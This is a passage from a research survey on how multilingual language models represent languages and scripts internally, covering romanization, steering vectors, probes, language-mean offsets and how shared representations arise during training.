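$$v_l = \frac{\bar{h}_l^{\text{Latin}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{native}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_l^{\text{Latin}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{native}} \rVert}$$

Adding a multiple of $v_l$ at every layer made the model answer in romanized Hindi when asked a question about time management in Devanagari. Subtracting it had the opposite effect and worked more reliably. A single vector averaged over Hindi and Arabic also turned most output in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. Applied in reverse, this vector pushed different languages toward different scripts, with Polish sometimes drifting toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai script and French toward Arabic script.

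To find the components involved, the researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads between runs on native-script and romanized versions of the same prompt. Five heads in layers 20 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest effect. The table shows how often interventions changed the script of Hindi answers.

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five heads at the first token only | 36% | 4% |
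| Copy five heads at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Switch off ten heads | 0% | 20% |

Copying five random heads had no effect. Heads identified on Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most of the five other languages tested, including Russian and Japanese. The effects were weaker in the 70B model, possibly because more heads influence the script.

The researchers conclude that Latin script is the model's default and that a small group of late heads controls whether the model uses other scripts. The last row of the table supports this, since switching off these heads changed the script only toward Latin. But 80% of the answers stayed in Devanagari, so other components must also help keep the native script.

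### Patching native and romanized input

To study input, Saji and colleagues adapted Dumas and colleagues' concept-patching experiment. In the donor prompt, they asked Gemma-2 9B to translate a Hindi word, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, into Italian. In the receiving prompt, they asked for the Italian translation of a Malayalam word with a different meaning. They copied the states at the end of the Hindi word into the receiving prompt and measured the probability of the Hindi word's Italian translation.

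Over 200 samples, the results for the two scripts were nearly identical at every starting layer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, which is 0 for identical distributions, was below 0.01, including when the group averaged donor states over several Indian languages. Later layers can therefore extract a simple concept from either spelling about equally well. Because the comparison uses average curves, it could miss individual words that the model decodes in only one script.

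*The Latin Substrate* gives an example of such a failure. Asked in Marathi for a short story, Llama-3.1-8B starts one about a small bird if the request is written in Devanagari. If the same request is in Latin letters, it describes something to make from five or six ingredients. This mistake probably happens because the Marathi word for "story", गोष्ट, and the Hindi word for "meat", गोश्त, both become "gosht" in Latin letters.

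### Units that respond to only one script

The patching result seems to conflict with a study of individual neurons by Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They looked for language-associated units, meaning neurons or sparse-autoencoder features that are active mainly for one language. For each unit, they estimated how often it is active in each language and turned these rates into shares $p_\ell$ that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

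$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

A unit active only on Hindi text has an entropy of 0, and a unit equally active in every language has the maximum entropy. The group selected low-entropy units.

They then romanized the same sentences, repeated the search, and compared the two sets of units using Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was typically below 0.3 for languages with non-Latin scripts. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, while the similarity for features stayed low throughout. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the units.

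Romanized text also shared almost no units with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect than changing the script, so these units seem to depend more on what the words look like than on grammar. The low overlap persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which translated romanized text much better than the smaller models. A failure to understand the text is therefore not the main cause.

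The romanization style may have lowered the overlap. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues used a general-purpose transliteration tool, which tends to produce formal spellings such as "phūla". The tool used in RomanLens imitates how people type, and models have probably read far more text in that style.

### How meaning can be shared when these units are not

The two results are compatible because the entropy test leaves out units that are active in many languages. A neuron that represents flowers in Hindi, English and Chinese would have high entropy, so the test would never select it. The test shows that a model's markers of language depend on script, but not whether its representation of meaning does.

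Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, avoided this selection by comparing all the active features. Serbian is convenient for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. The study tested Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence.

| Sentences compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
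|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If two versions of a sentence each activate 100 features, a similarity of 0.58 means they share about 73. The other 27 in each version could all be specific to one script. A study of only those features would find no overlap, even though the two versions share most of their active features.

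The shared part also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for identical sentences and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Serbian is probably an easy case, though, since both spellings are standardized and common.

The script-specific neurons appear to help control the output language. In Llama-3.2-1B, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons that respond only to native-script Hindi with their average values on English text, and the model's output switched to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons that respond to both native and romanized Hindi had little effect, which suggests that these shared neurons contain little information about the choice of language. The experiment does not show that the model needs the shared neurons for meaning, because it replaced their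 values with plausible ones instead of removing them.

Even when a model represents most of the meaning the same way in both scripts, its answers can differ. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested models on sorting health messages by urgency in five Indian languages and Nepali. In one experiment, they kept only messages that the model had understood in both scripts, as judged by another model from its written reasoning. The tested model scored 74.8 out of 100 on native script, about the same as on English, but 70.9 on romanized text. Judging from written reasoning can miss subtle misunderstandings, so some of this gap may still come from comprehension errors.

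### Romanization as a training aid

Researchers used romanization to improve language technology long before anyone looked for it inside models. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) traces its use to translation systems of the 2000s, which used it to handle names missing from their dictionaries. It later helped systems process social media posts that mix English with romanized Hindi or Arabic.

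With multilingual models, the main purpose of romanization became transfer between languages. For example, converting Uyghur from Arabic to Latin script helped mBERT, an early multilingual model, use what it had learned from Turkish, a related language written in Latin script. But romanizing Mingrelian made results worse, because mBERT had already been trained on Georgian, a related language written in the same script as Mingrelian.

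Much of the benefit of romanization comes from shared tokens. In an experiment that Jayakumar and colleagues describe, researchers trained models on romanized text, phonetic symbols or text in a substitution cipher. Romanization worked best, apparently because it let the tokenizer form longer tokens that keep a similar meaning across languages.

Adding romanized text made hidden states more similar for unrelated sentences as well as for translations, so researchers added a training objective that rewards the model for distinguishing translation pairs from random ones. Even with this objective, better alignment did not consistently improve performance on other tasks.

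Romanizing all the training text has little effect on accuracy for most types of script. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small encoders, which analyse text but do not generate it, from scratch on either native or romanized text. Averaged over five tasks, scores for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese were almost unchanged. The Chinese score fell from 78.4 to 74.1 with a simple romanization and to 76.3 with one that keeps more distinctions. The Japanese score also fell. Both drops probably happened because many different characters in each language have the same romanized form.

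The case for romanizing input is much weaker for current generative models. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the 2024 method RomanSetu cut the number of tokens by a factor of two to four and matched native-script performance on a range of tasks. But newer tokenizers handle many native scripts better, and romanizing Hindi slightly increases GPT-4o's token count.

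Romanized text usually lowers accuracy as well. In *5-Dialects-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on Bangla dialects in native and Latin script. When translating into English without examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 BLEU with native script and 40.1 with romanized text, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42.5 to 26.9. Native script also scored higher on two other measures in all 19 combinations of model and method. Romanized text did not need more tokens overall, so the group attributes most of the loss to distinctions that Latin spelling removes, such as vowel length.

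Writing out intermediate steps may reduce this loss. When the models reasoned step by step, five of the seven had slightly or clearly higher BLEU scores on romanized text than on native script. The prescribed steps included transliteration, which may have helped the models recover the native spelling. But native script still did better on the other two measures, so this advantage is uncertain.

Converting romanized text back to native script can help if the converter uses context. Jawad and colleagues tried fixed letter-by-letter rules, which recovered essentially none of the lost performance. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o do the conversion for their health messages:

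| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native-script messages | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized messages converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The native and romanized messages came from different users, so the first row is only a rough comparison. The last two rows use the same messages and show that much of the missing information can be recovered from context, though the models did not fully use it when they read the romanized text directly.

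Romanization can still help when a model knows little of a language and confuses it with a neighbour. Tulu, a language of southern India, is often written in the script of Kannada, which has far more speakers. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports that romanized prompts made Gemini 2.0 Flash confuse the two languages less and lowered the average number of tokens per word from 3.2 to 1.4.

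## How much language and script information remains

Translations can have similar hidden states in the middle layers even if those states still reveal the language of the text. One study finds that language is almost as easy to identify in the middle layers as in any other layer, while another finds a steep drop. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from how the studies identify the language.

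### Identifying the language at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B on 400,000 sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Each sentence was available in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the token states of each sentence into one vector, computed the mean vector of each language, and checked which language's mean was closest to each sentence's vector.

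Even at layer 8, 99.7% of Portuguese sentences, 98.4% of Spanish ones and 99.1% of French ones were closest to their own language's mean. For translated TED talks, the shares at that layer were 96% to 98%. In both collections, the shares were lowest at layers 2 and 3, not in the middle layers.

Martins and Dunn also trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify more than 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences per language. The table shows its F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications and have a maximum of 1.

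| Layer | All languages | Spanish | Portuguese | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The average falls by only 0.03 and does not recover in the last layers, so there is no dip specific to the middle layers. Spanish and Portuguese even become slightly easier to identify after the first layer. Some scores mostly reflect script. Thai is the only language in the dataset that uses Thai script, while the classifier confuses Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari.

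A model can also get information about the language from context, not just from spelling. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. Martins and Dunn put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each of 70 such strings and measured only the hidden states of the ambiguous string. These states generally moved toward the mean for the preceding sentence's language, with smaller shifts in the first and last layers. The string's tokens were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the context.

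The language means also depend on the type of text. At layer 15, all of these short test sentences, including the clearly Portuguese and Spanish ones, were closest to the French mean computed from Europarl.

### Why nearest neighbours give a different result

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used nearest neighbours to identify the language of FLORES-200 sentences from Qwen2.5-0.5B's vectors. This method finds the labelled sentences with the most similar vectors and predicts the most common language among them. The group also trained a linear probe on the same model's hidden states. The scores are F1 out of 100.

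| Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| Linear probe | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |

Translations were also most alike in the middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.59 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. Lopo's group conclude that stronger alignment leaves less language-specific information. The linear probe's score fell by just 2.4 points, which supports only a weak version of this claim. The two studies largely agree when the classifier is linear.

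A nearest-neighbour search compares whole vectors, so a sentence about volcanoes may be closest to volcano sentences in other languages. A linear probe can discard the topic and use only the directions that distinguish languages. Comparing a sentence with each language's average vector also reduces the influence of topic, because topics largely cancel out over many sentences.

The results also depend on which languages are tested. Martins and Dunn's comparison of means included only three languages, while FLORES-200 has many closely related languages that are easy to confuse. On NusaX, which consists mostly of local languages of Indonesia, the nearest-neighbour score in Qwen's middle layer was only 25.1, but the linear probe still scored 87.1.

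The effects of pooling and of the model are harder to judge because neither study ran both models with the same method. Averaging over tokens gives a lot of weight to frequent function words, which are strong clues to the language, and can make the layers look more alike than they are. A comparison based on the last token might therefore show a larger change with depth.

Lopo's group also tested LaBSE, a model trained to give translations similar final vectors. Translations had almost the same average cosine in its middle layer (0.76) and last layer (0.75), but the nearest-neighbour score for identifying the language fell from 78.9 to 3.9. Raw cosine is therefore a poor guide to how identifiable the language is. A linear probe still scored 70.9 in the last layer.

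### A two-dimensional example

Alignment and language identity can coexist, as a small example shows. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, where $x$ represents meaning and $y$ represents language:

| | English ($y = 3$) | French ($y = -3$) |
|---|---|---|
| flower ($x = 1$) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| snow ($x = -1$) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −3) |

The sign of $y$ identifies the language perfectly. But the closest of the other three states to the English "flower" is the English "snow", at a distance of 2, while the French "fleur" is at a distance of 6. The same happens for every word, so searching for the nearest neighbour always returns a word with the wrong meaning.

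The English states have a mean of (0, 3) and the French states have a mean of (0, −3). Subtracting each language's mean moves both words for "flower" to (1, 0) and both words for "snow" to (−1, 0). Each word is now at a distance of 0 from its translation and 2 from the other meaning, so retrieval is perfect. The meanings already had the same arrangement in both languages before the subtraction, but the distance between the languages hid this.

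Now suppose the languages are closer together, at $y = 0.5$ and $y = -0.5$. Without any subtraction, each word is at a distance of 1 from its translation and 2 from the other word in its own language. Each word's nearest neighbour is therefore its translation, so identifying languages by nearest neighbours always fails. A linear probe that uses the sign of $y$ still identifies the language correctly every time. The middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B shows a milder version of this pattern.

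In this second version, every state is still closer to its own language's mean (distance 1) than to the other language's (about 1.4). Martins and Dunn's comparison of means would therefore give a perfect score here too, even though meaning has more influence than language on which states are close together. So the comparison cannot establish their conclusion that language outweighs content at every layer.

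Retrieval results also depend on which texts the search includes. In the original example, a search among only the French words correctly finds "fleur", because "neige" is slightly farther away, at about 6.3. Translation retrieval such as MEXA searches only the other language, so it can give a perfect score even when the languages are far apart. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) tested the harder case of searching a pool of texts in many languages, using embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search. Language-related features biased the results toward the query's own language, and masking those features gave consistent and often large improvements.

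### Language means and subspaces

The example is a simple case of an offset model, in which the hidden state of sentence $i$ in language $\ell$ is

$$h_{i,\ell} = m_i + \mu_\ell + \varepsilon_{i,\ell}$$

Here $m_i$ depends only on meaning, $\mu_\ell$ is the same for all sentences in a language, and $\varepsilon_{i,\ell}$ is the remainder. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, subtracting the language means would make the states of translations identical and remove all information about the language.

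Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, subtracted each language's mean representation in multilingual encoders. In XLM-R, this raised the accuracy of translation retrieval among six languages from 88.3% to 92.3%. A linear map fitted on translated sentences reached 99.6%, so the languages differed by more than an offset. In mBERT, a similar encoder, a classifier for 73 languages was still 85.3% accurate after the subtraction, down from 96.0%.

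Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, extended this into a fuller geometric account. For each of 88 languages, they found the directions along which XLM-R's token states vary most, typically 335 of the 768 dimensions. These directions, together with the language's mean, define its subspace. They then replaced each hidden state with the closest point in a subspace and measured how well the model still predicted missing words:

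| Subspace | Effect on predictions in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| The text's own language | slightly worse |
| Another language | much worse |
| Another language, moved to the mean of the text's own language | only moderately worse than with its own subspace |

Representations of different languages vary along similar directions but around different means. In layers 6 to 11 of a 12-layer model, the average difference between two languages' subspaces, ignoring their means, was comparable to a rotation of less than five degrees.

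Chang and colleagues also found directions that separate languages and stay nearly the same from layer 5 to layer 9. States along these directions clustered loosely by language family, but more by script in the early and final layers. Other directions separated nouns from verbs similarly in every language. The states of different languages thus share many of the directions that represent other properties, though they do not mix in one region.

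Subtracting the language offset can make translations easier to match in recent generative models. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, 2026) tested two models that process both images and text, using image descriptions in English and ten other languages. They estimated each language's mean on half of the descriptions and tested retrieval on the other half. Subtracting the means raised accuracy between English and the other languages from 97.1% to 99.98% in InternVL3.5-14B and from 96.4% to 99.97% in Qwen3-VL-8B. For Hindi, it rose from about 89% to 99.97% in both. The models were probably also given the image, which is the same for every language, so matching text alone may be harder.

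*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that shifting hidden states by language means worked about as well when the means came from unrelated texts in English, Thai and Chinese as when they came from translations. This suggests that the offsets are fairly stable, although the texts in each language still have to be of a similar kind.

### Where the offset model fails

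Near-perfect retrieval only requires a translation to be closer than the alternatives. The offset model makes the stronger prediction that translating any sentence from English into Hindi should move its hidden state by the same vector. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mathematics problems in eleven languages and the hidden state at the last prompt token.

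The differences between eleven language means span at most ten dimensions. If $v$ is the difference between the states of two translations, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those dimensions, the share of the difference that they explain is

$$\rho_U(v) = \frac{\lVert U^\top v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The offset model predicts that the estimated dimensions capture 100% of the difference between translations. When the group estimated the dimensions on competition problems and tested them on school problems, the share fell to a low of 24% to 45%, between 51% and 67% of the way through the model. With new problems from the original collection, the lowest shares were 42% to 59%. So even within one type of text, about half of the difference between translations can vary from sentence to sentence. Some of this variation must come from word order and tokenization,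 and using a single token probably adds more than averaging over a sentence would.

The explained part is not purely about language either. In two of the four models, the ten directions of greatest variation in the states, found without language labels, explained slightly more than the language means did.

Punglia and colleagues then removed the ten dimensions and tried to identify the language from what remained. In three of the models, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original states fell to 24–36% at the layers where these dimensions explained the least. But one trained on the altered states was more than 99.7% accurate in every test. Removing the differences between the means therefore does not erase information about the language, which is available in many directions.

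The offset model is thus a good approximation for matching translations, but it doesn't fully describe how languages differ. Script may be part of what it leaves out, since many units that respond mainly to one language stop responding when the text is romanized.

### Choosing the output language

Some of the remaining information affects which language the model writes in. Zheng and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B to describe 200 images each in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. At layers 14 to 27, they shifted the text's hidden states from the requested language's mean toward the English mean. A shift of about 0.3% of the hidden state's length was enough to switch every answer to English. The English answers still mentioned 53% to 55% of the labelled objects, compared with 44% to 59% in the original languages.

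Shifting the states back at layers 29 to 39 restored the language in 70% of the Japanese answers and all of the Korean and Vietnamese ones, but the answers now mentioned only 5% to 10% of the objects. The researchers conclude that a late shift can restore the language but not the content that the earlier shift affected. The late shift may also have caused the damage, since it had to be fairly strong to return the model to the original language.

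Lopo's group used similar language vectors to keep Qwen2.5-0.5B in the requested language. They found the 100 directions in the middle layer that best separate languages, then subtracted the source language's mean within these directions and added the target language's mean. This raised the instruction-tuned version's pass rate on a benchmark for unwanted language switches from 63.0% to 81.5%. Vectors from the base model worked as well as vectors from the tuned model, so instruction tuning seems to have left them largely intact.

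Answering in the right language does not guarantee a good answer. When researchers shifted a small model's output from English to Thai, human raters gave the answers an average of 1.1 out of 5 for naturalness. The model's answers to ordinary Thai prompts scored 1.7, so its weak Thai explains much of the low rating.

### Does removing language information improve reasoning?

If a model solves problems in a shared space, language-specific information might interfere. *When Less Language is More* (2025) tested this by removing language components from the middle layers and restoring them in higher layers. This improved multilingual reasoning in several model families.

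Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this method on Qwen2.5-7B. They counted an answer as fully successful only if it was both correct and in the language of the problem:

| Change to the hidden states | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Version with the most correct answers | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Version with the most fully successful answers | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

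The version with the most correct answers often made the model switch languages. The gain in the last row is small, and the group chose that version using the same problems they measured it on. These results do not refute the earlier study, which tuned the strength of the change for each language and reported gains in both accuracy and language.

The group also improved accuracy without changing any hidden states. When they replaced the worked examples in the prompt with English ones, Qwen2.5-7B gave 1.8 percentage points more correct answers but used the right language 65 points less often. For GLM-Z1-9B, they combined English examples with an explicit instruction to answer in the language of the problem. Correct answers rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and answers in the right language from 94.5% to 97.0%. A model can therefore benefit from an English context and still answer in another language,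 so better reasoning does not require erasing the language.

### Inconsistent answers across languages

Language-specific processing might also explain why models give different answers to the same question in different languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranked the answer options in two languages. They then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the options in the question's language with those of their English translations.

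The languages in which a model favoured the native wording over the English one often had less consistent answers. The table shows the correlation between this preference and consistency in Qwen2.5 models:

| Model size | Belebele (122 languages) | mMMLU (15 languages) | mHellaSwag (10 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7 billion | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 32 billion | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

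The relationship between the lens readings and consistency is strong on mHellaSwag but absent in the largest model on Belebele, which covers by far the most languages. Larger models favoured the native wording more and were more accurate overall, so language-specific processing is not always harmful. Script or the amount of training text could influence both the readings and consistency. The readings also capture only part of the language information in a hidden state, and the raw lens can overstate English.

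To test whether the language offset affects a model's answers, Lim and colleagues shifted the state at the last token toward English by adding the difference between the English mean and the question language's mean. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this increased both accuracy and consistency with English, while the opposite shift reduced both. The method helped larger models less. On two of the three tests, it could make Qwen2.5-32B's answers more consistent but less accurate.

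Information about the language can also be easy to read from the hidden states without causing misalignment. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) found that erasing the direction that identifies the language at the output hardly changed how well the encoders matched text to images. But replacing the hidden state at an earlier layer with one from a parallel text restored retrieval for low-resource languages, so the failure came from how the hidden states developed over the layers.

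Giving the same answer in every language is not always desirable, because some questions have different correct answers in different places. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) treats the loss of cultural knowledge as a possible downside of alignment. One of its methods steers a middle layer toward English and a deeper layer toward the local context.

### Typos and encodings

All these experiments compare languages, so they do not show whether typos or encodings remain as easy to identify as languages do. The closest evidence is the letter-counting probe for leetspeak-style words, but it did not test whether the hidden states contain information about whether a word was altered.

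Researchers could directly test how much language and script information remains at each layer by training a classifier to distinguish clean, misspelled and encoded versions of the same sentences, while controlling for the number of tokens. Subtracting the mean representation of each encoding would show how much a constant offset between encoded and plain text lowers the U-Scores of ciphers in Llama-3.3-70B.

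## How training produces the shared representation

Next-token prediction never directly rewards a model for giving an English sentence and its Hindi translation similar hidden states, so the similarity needs another explanation. Researchers have proposed five main causes, which can also work together:

| Possible cause | How it could make translations more alike |
|---|---|
| Shared parameters | all languages pass through the same weights, so learning from one affects the others |
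| Overlapping vocabulary | names, digits and loanwords have the same token in several languages and can link the words around them |
| Translations in the training text | the model can use a sentence to predict its translation |
| Limited capacity | storing a concept once takes less space than storing it separately for each language |
| Common structure | languages describe the same world, so their words relate to one another in similar ways |

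### Shared tokens

*False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of vocabulary overlap by training 24 small models, each on English and one other language. Overlap was removed by renumbering tokens. With a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, token 500 stays 500 in English text but becomes $500 + N$ in Spanish text. The tokenizer still splits the text the same way, but the network receives no indication that the two tokens are the same string.

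The group then fine-tuned each model, in English only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows each model's accuracy on this task in the other language. Guessing would give 33%.

| Language | All tokens shared | Only those with similar meanings | Only those with different meanings | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
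| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

Without shared tokens, the models transferred almost nothing to Chinese or Arabic. Tokens with similar meanings helped most in these languages, although they made up only 10% to 20% of the text. Many of them were English words that writers had mixed into Chinese or Arabic sentences.

Some similarity between words with related meanings remained without shared tokens, so shared tokens are not the only cause. Kallini and colleagues also note that earlier experiments on BERT-style encoders found only small benefits from token overlap, so its importance may depend on the type of model.

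### Translations in the training text

Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that including translations in the training data made little difference to alignment between languages (*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*). They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish, with translation pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the 200 billion training tokens.

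All four models ended up about equally aligned. Their scores on PWCCA, one of the older similarity indices, peaked at about 0.7, well above the scores for shuffled pairs. Translation pairs may have sped up the early stages. When the researchers steered the models from English into Finnish during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with the most pairs stayed closest to its normal coherence.

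For all four models, 5% of the training text came from the same translation collections, to keep the subject matter similar. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of seeing a sentence next to its translation. The web text may also have contained translations that the filters missed.

*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar limit for whole documents. Placing each document beside its translation helped models use information across languages but did not consistently improve their language understanding, while a two-stage training schedule did.

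### From separate to shared neurons

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied saved checkpoints from the training of BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer model. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to identify a sentence's language from the hidden state of one random token. After 1,000 steps, the probe worked well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to its early level. Identifying a language from one token is harder than identifying it from a sentence average, which may be why Martins and Dunn, who used averages, found almost no dip in the middle layers of Llama 3.2.

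The researchers also looked for neurons whose activity predicts that a sentence contains a particular concept, such as "earthquake". They tested 200 concepts in several languages and kept the 500 most predictive neurons for each concept and language. The overlap between languages grew during training until any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons, far more than chance would produce. Most of the sharing was in layers 10 to 17.

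Activating these neurons while the model generated text freely showed the same change. At step 10,000, activating neurons found with Spanish text mostly made the model write about the concept in Spanish. At step 400,000, it mostly made the model write in English. Activating neurons found with Swahili text never produced Swahili, so activating the shared neurons tends to produce text in languages with more training data.

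Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the change to limited capacity, suggesting that the model first learns each language separately, then saves space by merging what the languages have in common. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not vary capacity while holding everything else constant. A simple version of the idea predicts that larger models share less. Karne and Anthropic both found the opposite, but larger models often learn from more text, so their comparisons do not rule out a role for capacity. Simple compression also does not explain why the number of language-specific neurons in the English–Finnish models fell at first but then rose for the rest of training.

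Körner and colleagues found shared concepts much earlier in EuroLLM's training. They repeated their concept-patching experiment at 26 checkpoints, and for most language pairs it already worked at early ones. This need not contradict the BLOOM results, because EuroLLM may have passed through a language-specific phase before its first checkpoint. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced over EuroLLM's 4 trillion training tokens, they are about 150 billion tokens apart, and Leino and Tiedemann saw alignment begin after only about 10 billion tokens.

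### Training with different language mixtures

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether a shared space needs a dominant language. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying English from 90% to 20% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of the four non-English languages.

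The group used cross-layer transcoders, the kind of network that Anthropic used to map Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder's features imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, and a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The group used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages.

In every mixture, features in the early and late layers were more language-specific, while those in the middle responded to more languages. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its most multilingual features in layers 5 and 6, so a shared space does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues' claim that the shared space is an architectural property goes further than their evidence, because they mainly varied the training data and their 4-layer models did not show the pattern.

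The last layers contain a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. Researchers switched off these features for the original language and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking. To make it the top prediction, they usually had to change other features too or try several strengths for the intervention. The late features help determine the output language but do not control it alone.

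### Separate models for each language

In all these experiments, each model learned several languages with the same parameters. Zhou and colleagues instead compared models that had each learned only one language, so the languages shared no parameters. Their main tests used small Goldfish models for nine languages, each with its own vocabulary and training text. The training text for the non-English models was at most 0.1% English.

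The models still arranged sentences similarly. Over all 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for FLORES translations, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. But CKA does not reveal how to convert one model's hidden states into another's. To find a conversion, the group put the states of parallel sentences into the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and solved the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

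$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

The expression on the right sums the squared differences between the converted states and their targets. The condition $W^\top W = I$ restricts $W$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. If the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the solution is $W^\star = UV^\top$.

For example, suppose an English model places "flower" at (1, 0) and "snow" at (0, 1), while a German model places "Blume" at (0, 1) and "Schnee" at (−1, 0). Comparing the coordinates directly would match "snow" with "Blume". Rotating the English vectors a quarter turn counterclockwise matches both words with their translations.

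For each language pair, the group fitted the rotation on 80% of about 5,000 parallel sentences and tested it on the rest. They compared it with two more flexible maps in the last layer:

| Map | Correct translation retrieved | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Linear map with an offset | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The flexible maps came closer to the target states but retrieved fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps distort the angles that cosine retrieval depends on. Rotations worked even better in the middle layers, where retrieval from English to French reached 98.1%.

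More training text made the models more alike, with CKA rising steadily as the text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Similar grammar had the same effect. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. The effect of model size is less certain. The Goldfish models trained on the two larger amounts of text also had more parameters, so part of the increase may come from size. Five independently developed models with about a billion parameters averaged 0.71, no higher than the much smaller Goldfish models, but they covered different languages and differed in design.

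In the group's patching test on capital cities, the rotated English states raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the receiving model's language. States from the receiving model did so in 76% to 98% of cases, and random states did so in about half. The score counts any increase, even if that capital did not become the model's top answer.

### What joint training adds

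These results are strong evidence that models can develop compatible representations without joint training. Text in different languages shares enough structure to produce similar arrangements. But separately trained models place those arrangements in different coordinates. Without a rotation to align them, retrieval is close to chance, and fitting the rotation took thousands of translated sentences.

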